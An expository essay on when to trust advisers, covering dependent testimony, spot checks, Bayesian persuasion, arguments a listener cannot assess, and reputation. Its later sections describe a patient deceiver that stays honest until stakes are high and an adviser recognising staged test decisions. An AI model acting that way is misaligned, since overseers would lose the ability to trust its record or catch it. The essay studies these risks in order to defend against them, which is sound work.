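In the fishing example, the deferrer starts with odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, that conditions are good. An honest adviser's report of "good" multiplies these odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises the deferrer's credence to 0.93. If a second, equally accurate adviser independently reports "good" too, the odds are multiplied by 9 again and the credence rises to 0.99. If the second adviser instead copies the first half the time and judges independently otherwise, the second factor is only 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, and the credence rises to 0.96.

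A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If one adviser and nine blind followers say "good", while two independent advisers say "bad", the odds of "good" are 1.5 × 9/81, or one to six. Goldman argues that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, they would not deserve more credence, because they depend more on their leaders' opinions.

An adviser who has heard the others' reasons can still add support by checking them, since the check might have caught a mistake. Goldman describes someone who hears another expert's reasons, looks for objections the expert had not considered, and agrees only after finding answers to them. But outsiders should not assume that experts are independent just because they see no evidence of copying, since people in the same field often share teachers and influences.

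Dishonesty can also make advisers' reports depend on each other. Suppose there is an even chance that the boatyard has paid all of the deferrer's advisers to say "go", and otherwise they are all honest and independent. One adviser who says "go" raises the deferrer's credence to 0.72, and two raise it to only 0.73. With ten, it falls to 0.67, because ten honest advisers would probably not all agree, so their agreement suggests that the boatyard has paid them. If the boatyard had decided separately whether to pay each adviser, two who said "go" would have raised the credence to 0.82.

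### Deferring fully to two experts

A deferrer may regard two people as experts on a claim p and want to apply Reflection to each of them. It would then adopt an expert's credence in p if it heard only from that expert. This is easy if the experts are sure to agree, or if the deferrer always sides with the same one when they disagree. Weatherson (2026), in *Deference and Infinite Frames*, examines whether the deferrer could instead adopt a credence between theirs when they disagree.

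Dmitri Gallow proved in 2018 that an agent cannot defer to each of two experts who may disagree by giving them fixed weights. Snow Zhang extended this to any rule that always gives a credence strictly between those of experts who disagree, provided each expert has only finitely many possible credences. To see why, suppose 0.9 is the highest credence either expert might have. If A's credence is 0.9, the deferrer's must average 0.9 over everything B might say. But the deferrer's credence will be 0.9 when B agrees and lower when B's is lower, so it can average 0.9 only if B always agrees. The same argument then applies to the next-highest credence, and so on down, so the experts can never disagree.

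Weatherson shows that this argument fails when there are infinitely many possible credences and no highest one. In his example, X, Y and Z are independent random numbers from a normal distribution centred on 0, and p is the claim that their sum is positive. One expert knows X and the other knows X + Y, but the deferrer doesn't know which is which because a coin toss decided it. The better-informed expert is likely to have the credence further from 0.5, so the deferrer should give that credence extra weight. If the experts' credences are 0.75 and 0.9, the deferrer should be about 86% sure that the second expert is better informed, and should settle on 0.88. If they are 0.75 and 0.5, it should favour the first and settle on 0.67.

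The impossibility results depend on the deferrer adopting the advisers' credence when both report the same one. That makes sense in Weatherson's example, where one adviser knows everything the other knows, but not when their evidence is independent. Suppose the deferrer and both advisers start from even odds, and each adviser is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. The deferrer would adopt a credence of 0.9 if either adviser alone reported it. It should adopt 0.5 if they disagree, but about 0.99 if both report 0.9. The deferrer can therefore defer fully to each adviser, even if each has only two possible credences, as long as it treats their agreement as extra evidence.

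### Advisers with opposed interests

Courts hear both sides of a case partly in the hope that each will reveal what the other hides. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that this competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker can verify what is revealed, is sophisticated, and knows which factors matter and what the parties want. Suppose the deferrer knows that the boatyard has a reliable weather forecast, which it can show or hide but not forge. If the boatyard does not show the forecast, the deferrer can infer that it is bad.

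If the deferrer is unsure whether the boatyard has a forecast, silence is harder to interpret. With a 70% chance that it has one, silence should lower the deferrer's credence in good conditions from 0.6 to 0.31. A naive deferrer would stay at 0.6 and go. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to protect someone unsophisticated or poorly informed, but that it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If a café owner has the same forecast and wants the deferrer to stay ashore, one of the two businesses will want to show it, whatever the forecast is. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the general condition for full disclosure is that, in each possible situation, someone wants that situation known.

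Advisers with opposing interests help less when the deferrer cannot verify what they say. Suppose each adviser has an even chance of being honest, and that if dishonest, the boatyard's adviser always says "go" and the café's always says "stay". If each recommends what suits its employer, the reports cancel out and the deferrer's credence stays at 0.6. If both say "go", the café's adviser must be honest, and the credence rises to 0.96.

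A deferrer who can hear only one adviser should usually prefer the one who benefits from what the deferrer would do anyway, because that adviser has no reason to invent advice that would change the decision. If a bad trip is a loss of 1, the deferrer would go without advice, and hearing the boatyard's adviser makes the decision worth 0.35, against 0.25 for the café's. If a bad trip is a loss of 3, the deferrer would stay at home. The boatyard's adviser is then no use, because their "go" is not convincing enough to change that decision, while the café's adviser is worth 0.21.

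### Spot checks

A deferrer can also check some of the adviser's reports, which can discourage lying as well as reveal it. If the boatyard pays the adviser 0.3 for each trip, and the adviser loses 3 when caught in a lie, then the adviser gains from lying only if the deferrer catches fewer than one lie in ten.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies what happens when lying has a cost, such as the risk of a penalty after a random audit. The adviser usually still exaggerates, because the deferrer expects it and would discount an honest statement, but the cost limits how much. In the budget example, suppose a manager who wants b more than the division needs faces an expected penalty of k times the square of the exaggeration. Exaggerating slightly more is worth the added penalty only until the exaggeration reaches about b/k. With a bias of 0.1 and k equal to 2, most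 managers add about 0.05 to their request, and the director can subtract it. The exceptions are managers with needs near the top of the range, who all make the highest possible request, so the director can't tell them apart.

When lying carried no penalty, delegating to a manager with a small bias was better than asking the manager for advice. Kartik finds that in this example, a large enough penalty for lying can make asking better, whatever the size of the bias.

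Spot checks are also evidence about the adviser, but what they show depends on how the deferrer chooses them. Suppose h is 0.5 and liars always say "go". If the deferrer picks five past "go" recommendations at random and finds that conditions were good each time, h rises to 0.90. But if those five recommendations came on five consecutive days, h should fall to 0.37, because an honest adviser would probably have said "stay" at least once. The deferrer therefore needs to know how often the adviser said "stay", as well as whether "go" was right.

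A bad outcome doesn't show whether an adviser lied or made a mistake, because even an honest adviser's "go" is wrong about 7% of the time. If the deferrer punishes every wrong "go" but never a wrong "stay", an honest adviser may start saying "stay" too often. To show that an adviser lied, the deferrer needs evidence of what the adviser believed at the time, such as its notes or the forecast it had read.

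An adviser with a clean record may also be lying rarely. If it lies in 1% of its reports, 100 random checks have a 37% chance of missing every lie, and the deferrer needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Rare lies can cause most of the harm if they concern the most important decisions, so it makes sense to check important reports more often than routine ones.

### Reversible trials

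A decision requires less trust if it can be reversed. Suppose a bad trip causes a loss of 3, but only 0.5 if the deferrer notices in time and turns back. If the deferrer always notices, following the advice is worth at least 0.4, even if the adviser is certainly a liar who always says "go". If it notices half the time, the average loss from a bad trip is 1.75, and the credibility the adviser needs falls from 0.59 to about 0.18. Being able to turn back helps little if the harm appears only after the trip.

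A trial can also show how well things go when the adviser decides. It measures the combined effect of the adviser's honesty, aims and accuracy, which is what matters for delegation, whereas an honesty check measures only the first. If the trial goes badly, the deferrer may not learn which of the three was at fault but still has a reason to take the decision back.

The deferrer can then raise the stakes as the adviser's credibility grows. If liars always say "go", the deferrer might start with trips that can lose 1, allow trips that can lose 3 once h reaches 0.59, and risk 10 only once h reaches 0.96. This works if a liar behaves the same way at every stage. An adviser that stays honest until the stakes are high would pass every early trial, and its good record would give it access to the decisions where it could do the most harm.

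## How true evidence can steer a rational listener

Spot checks can catch an adviser who lies, but an adviser can also influence a deferrer without saying anything false. Someone selling a car may mention its low mileage but not its accident, or pay only for the inspection it is most likely to pass. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition, which philosophers dispute.

### What manipulation is

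Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most definitions under three headings: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure.

Few everyday manipulative tactics bypass reason completely, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as people imagine. Someone who exaggerates a plan's merits, for example, needs the listener to reason from the exaggeration. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum therefore define manipulation as *hidden* influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers misdirection and the use of people's biases, but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Radim Belohrad thinks that manipulators always hide their real intentions, but a teenager who nags a parent for a phone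 doesn't. Cohen (2020) adds in *Manipulation and Deception* that people sometimes cooperate in their own emotional manipulation.

One could drop the secrecy and count every non-rational influence as manipulation, but that would include dressing well for a job interview.

On the trickery view, which Robert Noggle defended in 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. Supporters of this view disagree about whose standards count. If the influencer's own standards count, then someone who sincerely spreads a false belief isn't manipulating anyone. The view also seems not to cover peer pressure and emotional blackmail, whose targets may understand their situation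 well.

The pressure view explains those cases better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to stay on good terms, without being convinced or strictly forced. But pressure can't explain every case, because Iago mostly manipulates without it. Some philosophers accept that manipulation can be either trickery or pressure, which leaves open what the two have in common. Felicia Ackerman thinks no single feature is present in every case.

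Philosophers also disagree about how much intent manipulation requires. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. Michael Klenk argues that it is enough to disregard whether one's method shows the other person any reasons. The disagreement matters for software that tests many versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells most. Such software may settle on tactics that would look manipulative if a person had chosen them, although nobody intended that result.

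### Leaving out true facts

A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation if they hear the survival rate. A perfectly rational patient would treat the two statements alike, so this framing works only on people who reason imperfectly. Omitting a fact is harder to resist, because even a perfectly rational patient can't take into account a fact they haven't heard.

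Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers a speaker who believes a conclusion and argues for it honestly, but hides a fact because the listener might take it as evidence against the conclusion. Breakey counts this as manipulation if the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. The charge is harder to make against a salesperson, since customers know that salespeople present one side and can look elsewhere for the other. Lack of time also excuses omissions, though not in a long discussion.

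Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that someone can manipulate another person using only good reasons or sound arguments. In one of his examples, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies, and Jacques believes that life would be pointless without God. James finds the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. James does not interfere with Jacques's reasoning, and his plan depends on Jacques reasoning well. It seems natural to say that James used his cousin's reasoning as a tool, though one could reply that what he did was terrible but not manipulation.

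### The prosecutor and the judge

In these cases the listener doesn't know what the speaker is doing. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether someone could steer a perfectly rational listener who does know. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 0.5. She and the prosecutor both start with a credence of 0.3.

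The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and whom to question. The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result. If he doesn't investigate, she always acquits. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. His best choice is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. The results for 100 defendants are as follows.

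| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's credence in guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | convicts all 60 |
| Clears the defendant | 0 | 40 | 0 | acquits all 40 |

The judge convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She isn't making a mistake, because half of the people she convicts are guilty and she has no way to tell which half. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the odds are exactly even. If she acquitted at even odds, the prosecutor could implicate 29 innocent people instead of 30, which would raise her credence in each defendant's guilt to about 0.51 and still get 59 convictions.

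The evidence convinces her because it sometimes clears people. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a car salesman who admits that a car is wrong for certain buyers, which makes the others more willing to pay for it.

### What limits the prosecutor

The prosecutor can't choose an investigation that makes guilt look more likely *on average*. If the judge expected the evidence to raise her credence on average, she should have raised it already. Let μ<sub>0</sub> be her credence before the investigation, and τ(μ) the probability that the result will leave her with credence μ. Then

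$$\sum_\mu \tau(\mu)\,\mu = \mu_0.$$

Kamenica and Gentzkow call this condition *Bayes plausibility*. In the example, the judge's average credence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The condition also shows why 60% is the most the prosecutor can achieve. The judge's credence must be at least 0.5 whenever she convicts, so if she convicted more than 60% of the time, her average credence would be above 0.3.

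The judge's rationality imposes only one limit, Bayes plausibility. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that for any set of credences whose average equals the prior, some investigation will produce it. The prosecutor can therefore choose the credences he wants and then work out the investigation. To leave the judge with a credence of 0.5 with probability 0.6, the evidence must point to guilt for 3/7 of innocent defendants (0.5 × 0.6/0.7).

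Their method for finding the best investigation, called *concavification*, uses a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's credence. Here the graph is flat at 0 up to a credence of 0.5, where it jumps to 1. An investigation with two possible results corresponds to two points on this graph. The prosecutor's average payoff is the height of the straight line between them at a credence of 0.3.

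| Judge's credence after the two results | Height of the line at 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (the whole truth) | 0.30 |
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.60 |

The highest line starts at 0 because the judge acquits at any credence below 0.5, so the prosecutor loses nothing by making the defendants who will be acquitted look completely innocent. Doing so lets him make more of the others look just guilty enough to convict. In general, the best payoff at each starting credence lies on the lowest curve that is never below the graph and never bends upwards. Someone in the prosecutor's position gains by providing evidence wherever that curve is above the graph.

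The boatyard from the fishing example could do the same by choosing which forecast the deferrer sees. If a bad trip loses 1, the deferrer will go anyway, so the boatyard has no reason to provide a forecast. If a bad trip loses 3, the deferrer will go only at a credence of 0.75 or more. The boatyard then does best by providing a forecast that is always "good" when conditions are good and "good" half the time when they are bad. The deferrer goes on 80% of days and gains nothing on average, the same as if it stayed at home, whereas with a perfect forecast it would gain 0.6 on average.

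All this works only if the boatyard or the prosecutor cannot change or hide the result. If the prosecutor could say whatever he liked after seeing the evidence, he would always say "guilty", so the judge would learn nothing from him and would always acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow think that their assumption fits many real situations. Prosecutors in the United States must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and leading journals require researchers to register clinical trials in advance. These rules prevent people from hiding a result, but not from choosing a study that is likely to produce the result they want.

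### Steering and harm

The prosecutor steers the judge's decisions to suit himself. He gains a great deal, and she is no worse off by her own standards. If she acquits everyone, she is right about the 70 innocent defendants. With his investigation, she is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, which is also 70.

Good's theorem implies that a free investigation whose design she knows can't leave her worse off on average. But the theorem only compares having this evidence with having none, and a complete investigation would have let her get every case right. This one leaves her number of mistakes at 30 but changes who suffers from them, because she now convicts 30 innocent people instead of letting 30 guilty people go.

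If the judge is wrong about how the investigation is conducted, she can be much worse off. Suppose she thinks it is impartial and right 90% of the time, but the prosecutor always reports guilt. Each report raises her credence that the defendant is guilty to about 0.79, so she convicts everyone and is right in only 30 cases out of 100.

Smaller errors about the source also do harm. If the judge thinks the investigation implicates 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, but it implicates 40, she convicts 70 people and only 60% of all her verdicts are right. The prosecutor's best design leaves no margin for error, so each additional innocent person the investigation implicates adds a wrong verdict.

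Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms listeners in practice, the listeners may not be fully rational. The listeners may instead be mistaken about who controls the evidence, which can harm even someone who reasons perfectly.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *process harm* from *outcome harm*. On its account, manipulation always causes process harm, because it undermines a person's reasoning, but may or may not cause outcome harm. Tricking a friend into staying away from an abusive partner, for example, would cause process harm but have a good outcome. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Steering can occur without either process harm or outcome harm, as when the prosecutor steers the judge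 who knows about the investigation.

### Whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge

On most accounts, the prosecutor manipulates the judge when she wrongly thinks the investigation is impartial, because he hides what he is doing and gives her false beliefs. It is less clear whether he manipulates her when she knows how he designed the investigation.

There are good reasons to say that the prosecutor doesn't. He hides nothing from the judge and puts no pressure on her, and the evidence affects her only through her own correct reasoning. He doesn't seem to trick her, even by his own standards, because in this model he knows no more than she does and ends up with the same credence in guilt. Akbulut and colleagues say that rational persuasion has transparent goals and relies on evidence that can survive scrutiny, and his persuasion meets both conditions. Breakey's definition doesn't apply,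 since the judge has every reason to expect a one-sided investigation. The prosecutor also need not believe that the defendant is guilty, and what he did is closer to avoiding learning a fact than to suppressing one.

The prosecutor arguably does manipulate the judge. He could have found out the truth, but chose a test that implicates nearly half of all innocent people because it would bring more convictions. Like James, he uses another person's good reasoning to get what he wants. On Klenk's account, whether this is manipulation depends on whether he cares that his method shows the judge her real reasons, and he doesn't seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that selecting which true information to present might be manipulative. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe him as manipulating the judge's action, though economists often use the word loosely.

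The disagreement is mostly about whether manipulation depends on the influencer's attitude or on what happens to the other person's reasoning. The second view seems more useful for someone deciding whether to defer, because it distinguishes advisers whose influence they can take into account from those whose influence they can't. On that view, the prosecutor who makes the design of his investigation public steers the judge without manipulating her, though she may still have good reason to object to the investigation.

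### How the listener can get better evidence

The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation because the prosecutor knows exactly how much evidence the judge needs. If the judge needed more, the prosecutor would have to provide it.

| Credence the judge needs to convict | Convictions per 100 defendants | Innocent people among them | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 45 | 55 |
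| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 3 | 97 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

A strict standard of proof protects defendants when the evidence is weak, and here it also gives the prosecutor a reason to collect stronger evidence. But the judge has to be able to keep to the standard. If she announces a threshold of 0.9 and the prosecutor expects her to convict at 0.5, he will carry on as before. A legal rule that binds her to the announced threshold would solve this.

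The first row also shows why a listener whose aims are closer to the adviser's may learn less. A judge who is more eager to convict needs less convincing, so the prosecutor clears only 25 innocent people instead of 40.

Being slow to change one's mind can have the same effect as a strict standard. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes listeners who move only part of the way towards the credence the evidence supports. If the judge moves halfway and the prosecutor knows this, he needs evidence that would justify a credence of 0.7 to win a conviction. She then convicts about 43 people and gets 87 verdicts right. Her stubbornness helps only because he designs the investigation around it.

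A second source can help even if it is often wrong. Suppose the judge can also hear an independent witness who is right 60% of the time. If the prosecutor doesn't expect this, the judge can follow the witness whenever the investigation points to guilt, which raises her accuracy from 70% to 76%. If he does expect it, he does best by making his evidence strong enough that she will convict whatever the witness says. She must then be at least 60% confident of guilt before she hears the witness, so he can make only 50 of the 100 defendants look guilty. She now gets 80 verdicts right, even though the witness never changes her verdict. A deferrer that valued the witness only by how often the testimony changed a verdict would miss this benefit.

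### Sources that the adviser sometimes controls

The prosecutor could commit himself to reporting whatever the investigation found, but many real sources can't guarantee this. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) study an adviser who announces how a source will report but can sometimes dictate the report instead. The source's *credibility* is the probability that it reports as announced. The listener knows this probability but can't tell whether the adviser dictated a particular report.

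In the main example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm can make a large investment, a small one or none.

| Firm's choice | Profit if the economy is good | Profit if it is bad | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large investment | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Small investment | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1 |
| No investment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

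The firm makes a large investment if its credence in a good economy is at least 0.75, and none if that credence is below 0.25. Without a report, it makes a small investment and expects a profit of 0.25. The leader commissions a report from the central bank. If the bank is fully credible, the leader's best report is right three quarters of the time. The firm then makes a large investment after good news and a small one after bad news, so its investment averages 1.5. Its expected profit is still 0.25, so the leader gets all the benefit, just as the prosecutor does.

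Now suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the leader controls the bank's report, in which case the report is always "good". If the official report were right only three quarters of the time, good news would raise the firm's credence to 0.625, which is too low for a large investment. The leader therefore has to commission a completely accurate official report. Good news then raises the firm's credence to 0.75, and the firm makes a large investment two thirds of the time and none otherwise. The leader's average falls to 1.33, while the firm's expected profit rises to 0.33.

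| Credibility of the bank | Leader's average | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Lipnowski and colleagues call the firm's gain *productive mistrust*, because the bank's weakness forces the leader to reveal bad news that a more trusted bank could have kept vague. But if credibility falls even slightly below two thirds, the firm makes only a small investment whatever the bank reports, and both sides lose what they had gained from the report. A sudden collapse like this is possible whenever the adviser would benefit from being able to commit to a report, but it rarely happens close to full credibility.

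Mistrust doesn't help every listener. Suppose the prosecutor can sometimes dictate the investigation's result. He can make up for the lost credibility by ordering a more accurate investigation. At a credibility of 0.8, the official investigation should implicate two in seven innocent defendants instead of three in seven, and his interference will bring the total back to 30 out of 70. He can keep the conviction rate at 60% this way until credibility falls to 4/7, when the official investigation has to be perfectly accurate. Below that, the judge acquits everyone. Her accuracy is 70% throughout, because the prosecutor was already telling her the whole truth about everyone he cleared. The central bank's bad news, by contrast, originally left the firm unsure, so the leader had more to reveal.

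A source may also be easier to influence in some circumstances than in others. Lipnowski and colleagues suggest that an autocrat may be more likely to control the media when the economy is rich in resources. The judge need only worry about how often the prosecutor can dictate the result when the defendant is *innocent*. If he can do so only when the defendant is guilty, he will truthfully report guilt, and she can trust the source as much as if he had no influence over it.

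## How an adviser can manipulate the grounds for trusting it

The judge could allow for the prosecutor's influence because she knew how he had designed the investigation. A deferrer rarely knows that much about a more capable adviser. It may be unable to follow the adviser's arguments, or to tell whether an adviser with a good record is sincere. The adviser may also influence the events it predicts, or the people who might expose it. A deferrer can therefore reason correctly from its beliefs and still trust the wrong adviser.

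### Arguments the listener cannot assess

A convincing argument is usually evidence for its conclusion, because true claims tend to have better arguments than false ones. How much evidence it provides depends on who is arguing. Suppose a skilled persuader convinces a listener 90% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false. A listener who starts with a credence of 0.5 and finds the argument convincing should raise it only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53. If the argument fails to convince, the listener's credence should change more, falling to about 0.33, because failure is twice as likely when the claim is false.

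An adviser can become more persuasive just by having many arguments to choose from. Suppose an argument picked at random convinces the listener 30% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If the listener starts with a credence of 0.5, being convinced should raise it to 0.75. But an adviser who privately tries out twenty such arguments and presents only the best will almost always find a convincing one if the claim is true, and 88% of the time if it is false. Being convinced should then raise the listener's credence only to 0.53, even if the argument is word for word the same. A more capable adviser may have more arguments to choose from, so for a listener who can't check the reasoning, its arguments can be weaker evidence than a less capable adviser's.

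Forgetting this can leave a deferrer worse off than if it had ignored the adviser. Suppose a bad fishing trip loses 3, and the boatyard's persuader always argues for going, with the success rates of 90% and 80%. A deferrer that goes whenever it is convinced loses 0.42 on average, while one that refuses to listen stays home and loses nothing.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, defends refusing to be persuaded by such arguments. (Learned helplessness is psychologists' term for giving up after repeated failure.) In the version on his later blog, Slate Star Codex, he describes reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed obviously right, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He broke this cycle by reading other cranks, who were just as convincing but contradicted one another. They couldn't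 all be right, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now believes the archaeology professors, and if someone offers him a good argument against them, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind.

Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian response when false arguments sound as convincing as true ones. He applies it only in fields he knows little about that are notorious for deceptive arguments. But he thinks most people should apply it much more widely, since politicians and swindlers could otherwise talk them into anything. He also defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies, given claims that at least half of medical studies are wrong.

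The policy also blocks true arguments. Suppose someone's credence in an unpopular truth is 0.01, and they hear five independent arguments for it, each three times as likely to convince them if the claim is true as if it is false. Their credence should rise to 0.71, but under the policy it stays at 0.01. Alexander accepts this. He thinks people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

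The policy's recommendation can also be unclear. A law student who commented on the essay had studied compulsory sterilisation in the United States and found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. When the Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, only one justice dissented. Distrust of clever arguments might have led someone to reject sterilisation, but trust in the established authorities would have led them to accept it.

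Alexander's experience with the cranks suggests that a listener can test an adviser's argument by asking the adviser to argue for the opposite conclusion too. If both cases are equally convincing, neither is worth much. An adviser who wants a particular answer can deliberately argue the other side badly, so it is better to get the opposing case from someone else. The listener then needs a reason to think this person is about as skilled as the adviser and is really trying.

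### Possibilities the listener has not considered

An adviser may also know of possibilities that the listener has ruled out. *Hide or Surprise?* (Galperti, 2015) adapts the example of the prosecutor and the judge to study this. A lawyer wants the largest possible refund for a client, and the judge wants the refund to equal the damage. The judge thinks the damage is either $0 or $2,000, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The lawyer knows that it can also be $1,000 or $3,000, and that the true probabilities of $0, $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000 are 0.35, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.1.

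As before, the lawyer designs an investigation, and the judge knows the design and sees the full result. The lawyer's best design has four possible results, shown below for 100 cases.

| Actual damage in the cases with this result | What the judge concludes | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| None in all 20 | No damage | $0 |
| None in 15, $2,000 in 15 | Either, with equal probability | $2,000 |
| $1,000 in nearly all of 30 | Certainly $2,000 | $2,000 |
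| $1,000 in 10, $3,000 in 10 | Either, with equal probability | $3,000 |

In the third row, the result also occurs very occasionally when the damage is $2,000. The judge thinks that $1,000 is impossible, so the judge takes the result as proof that the damage is $2,000. In the fourth row, neither of the amounts the judge expected could have produced the result, so the judge has to give up the original theory and, in Galperti's example, adopts the lawyer's. The refund averages $1,800, although the damage averages $1,000. Combining the two tactics gets the lawyer more than always hiding the unexpected amounts ($1,600) or never hiding them ($1,500).

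This judge is certain of the damage in 30 cases and wrong in nearly all of them, whereas the judge in the original example convicted innocent people but knew how often this happened. The evidence still helps somewhat, because this judge gets 45 refunds right, compared with 35 without an investigation.

Keeping a little credence for unlikely possibilities is a surprisingly good defence. Suppose the judge had given a credence of 0.05 to the damage being $1,000, and the third result occurs in 75% of cases where the damage is $1,000 and 1% of cases where it is $2,000. The judge would be about 93% sure that the damage was $1,000 after seeing that result. But this works only for possibilities the judge can describe. A general suspicion that something is missing is a reason to be less certain, but it doesn't help much in choosing a refund.

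### A record built in order to be spent

A deferrer that can't judge an adviser's arguments can look at how often the adviser has been right. This catches careless liars, but a patient deceiver gives the same answers as an honest adviser until the stakes are high enough. Suppose the deferrer starts with a credence of 0.5 that its adviser is honest, 0.4 that it is a careless liar and 0.1 that it is a patient deceiver. A long, flawless record rules out the careless liar and raises the credence that the adviser is honest to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. More good advice doesn't raise it further. If deceivers eventually start saying "go" every time, a credence of 0.83 is enough to justify a fishing trip that can lose 5, but a trip that can lose 10 requires 0.96, which no record of this kind can establish, however long it is.

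Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, analyses how an agent decides whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser can show that it is reliable only through its actions, so it benefits from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel uses this to explain how long-term arrangements can work without a binding contract, and also describes when the adviser benefits from exploiting its reputation.

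Suppose being trusted is worth 1 a day to an adviser, and after each day there is a 10% chance that the relationship will end for unrelated reasons. The expected value of being trusted in future is then 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the deferrer would discover any lie and stop trusting the adviser, the adviser benefits from lying only when it gains more than 9. With a 1% chance of ending, this threshold rises to 99. If the chance of ending is 10% but the deferrer discovers only one lie in ten, the threshold falls to 0.9. It falls to zero if the adviser knows that today is its last day.

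Reputation can therefore keep even a completely selfish adviser honest, provided that it expects to be consulted many more times, the deferrer is likely to discover lies, and no single lie would gain it too much. A deferrer may be able to limit that gain by keeping each decision small. It can even benefit from an adviser that means to betray it. On ordinary fishing trips, good advice is worth 0.3 more than acting alone, so a hundred trips gain 30. If the eventual betrayal loses the deferrer less than that, it still does better than it would have done alone.

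Discovering lies is harder when honest advisers also make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to this case. Its examples are company insiders and financial gurus, who can profit from misleading announcements that move share prices. Because these advisers' private information is imperfect, the public can't be sure whether a false announcement was a lie, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully found out.

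Suppose an honest guru is right 90% of the time, while an opportunist has equally good information but reverses one report in ten. The opportunist is right 82% of the time. If investors start out thinking a guru is equally likely to be honest or an opportunist, one wrong report lowers their credence that the guru is honest from 0.5 to 0.36, and six or seven right ones restore it. On average, it takes about 80 of the opportunist's reports to reduce the odds of honesty by a factor of ten, and about eight of those reports will be lies. If honest gurus were never wrong, a single wrong report would expose the opportunist.

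A deferrer may be able to catch a patient deceiver by staging decisions that only look important. Suppose nine out of ten apparently high-stakes decisions are staged, and the adviser can't tell which. If it lies, it gets the gain only one time in ten but loses its future business either way. If that business is worth 9, the adviser now needs a gain of 90 to justify lying. But a more capable adviser may be able to spot the staged decisions. If it recognises 90% of them, and never mistakes a real decision for a staged one, a gain of about 17 is enough.

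### Forecasts that cause what they predict

An adviser that never says anything false can still use its record to bring about the outcome it prefers. If a trusted analyst predicts that a sound bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The analyst's prediction will have been correct, but so would a prediction that the bank would survive.

Suppose a town is getting a ferry service. If residents expect it to survive its first year, enough of them will buy season tickets to give it a 70% chance. If they expect it to close, few will buy tickets and its chance will be 5%. An adviser whom everyone believes can announce a probability of either 0.7 or 0.05, and either will be correct once the adviser has announced it. More generally, let f(q) be the probability of an event after the adviser has announced a probability of q. The accurate forecasts are those for which

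$$f(q) = q.$$

If there are several, an adviser can choose between outcomes without ever sacrificing accuracy.

Theories that base trust on accuracy offer no protection here, because the forecast is accurate even though the adviser has made the situation worse. A resident who hears the forecast of 0.05 should adopt a credence of 0.05, and would do well to bet on the ferry closing.

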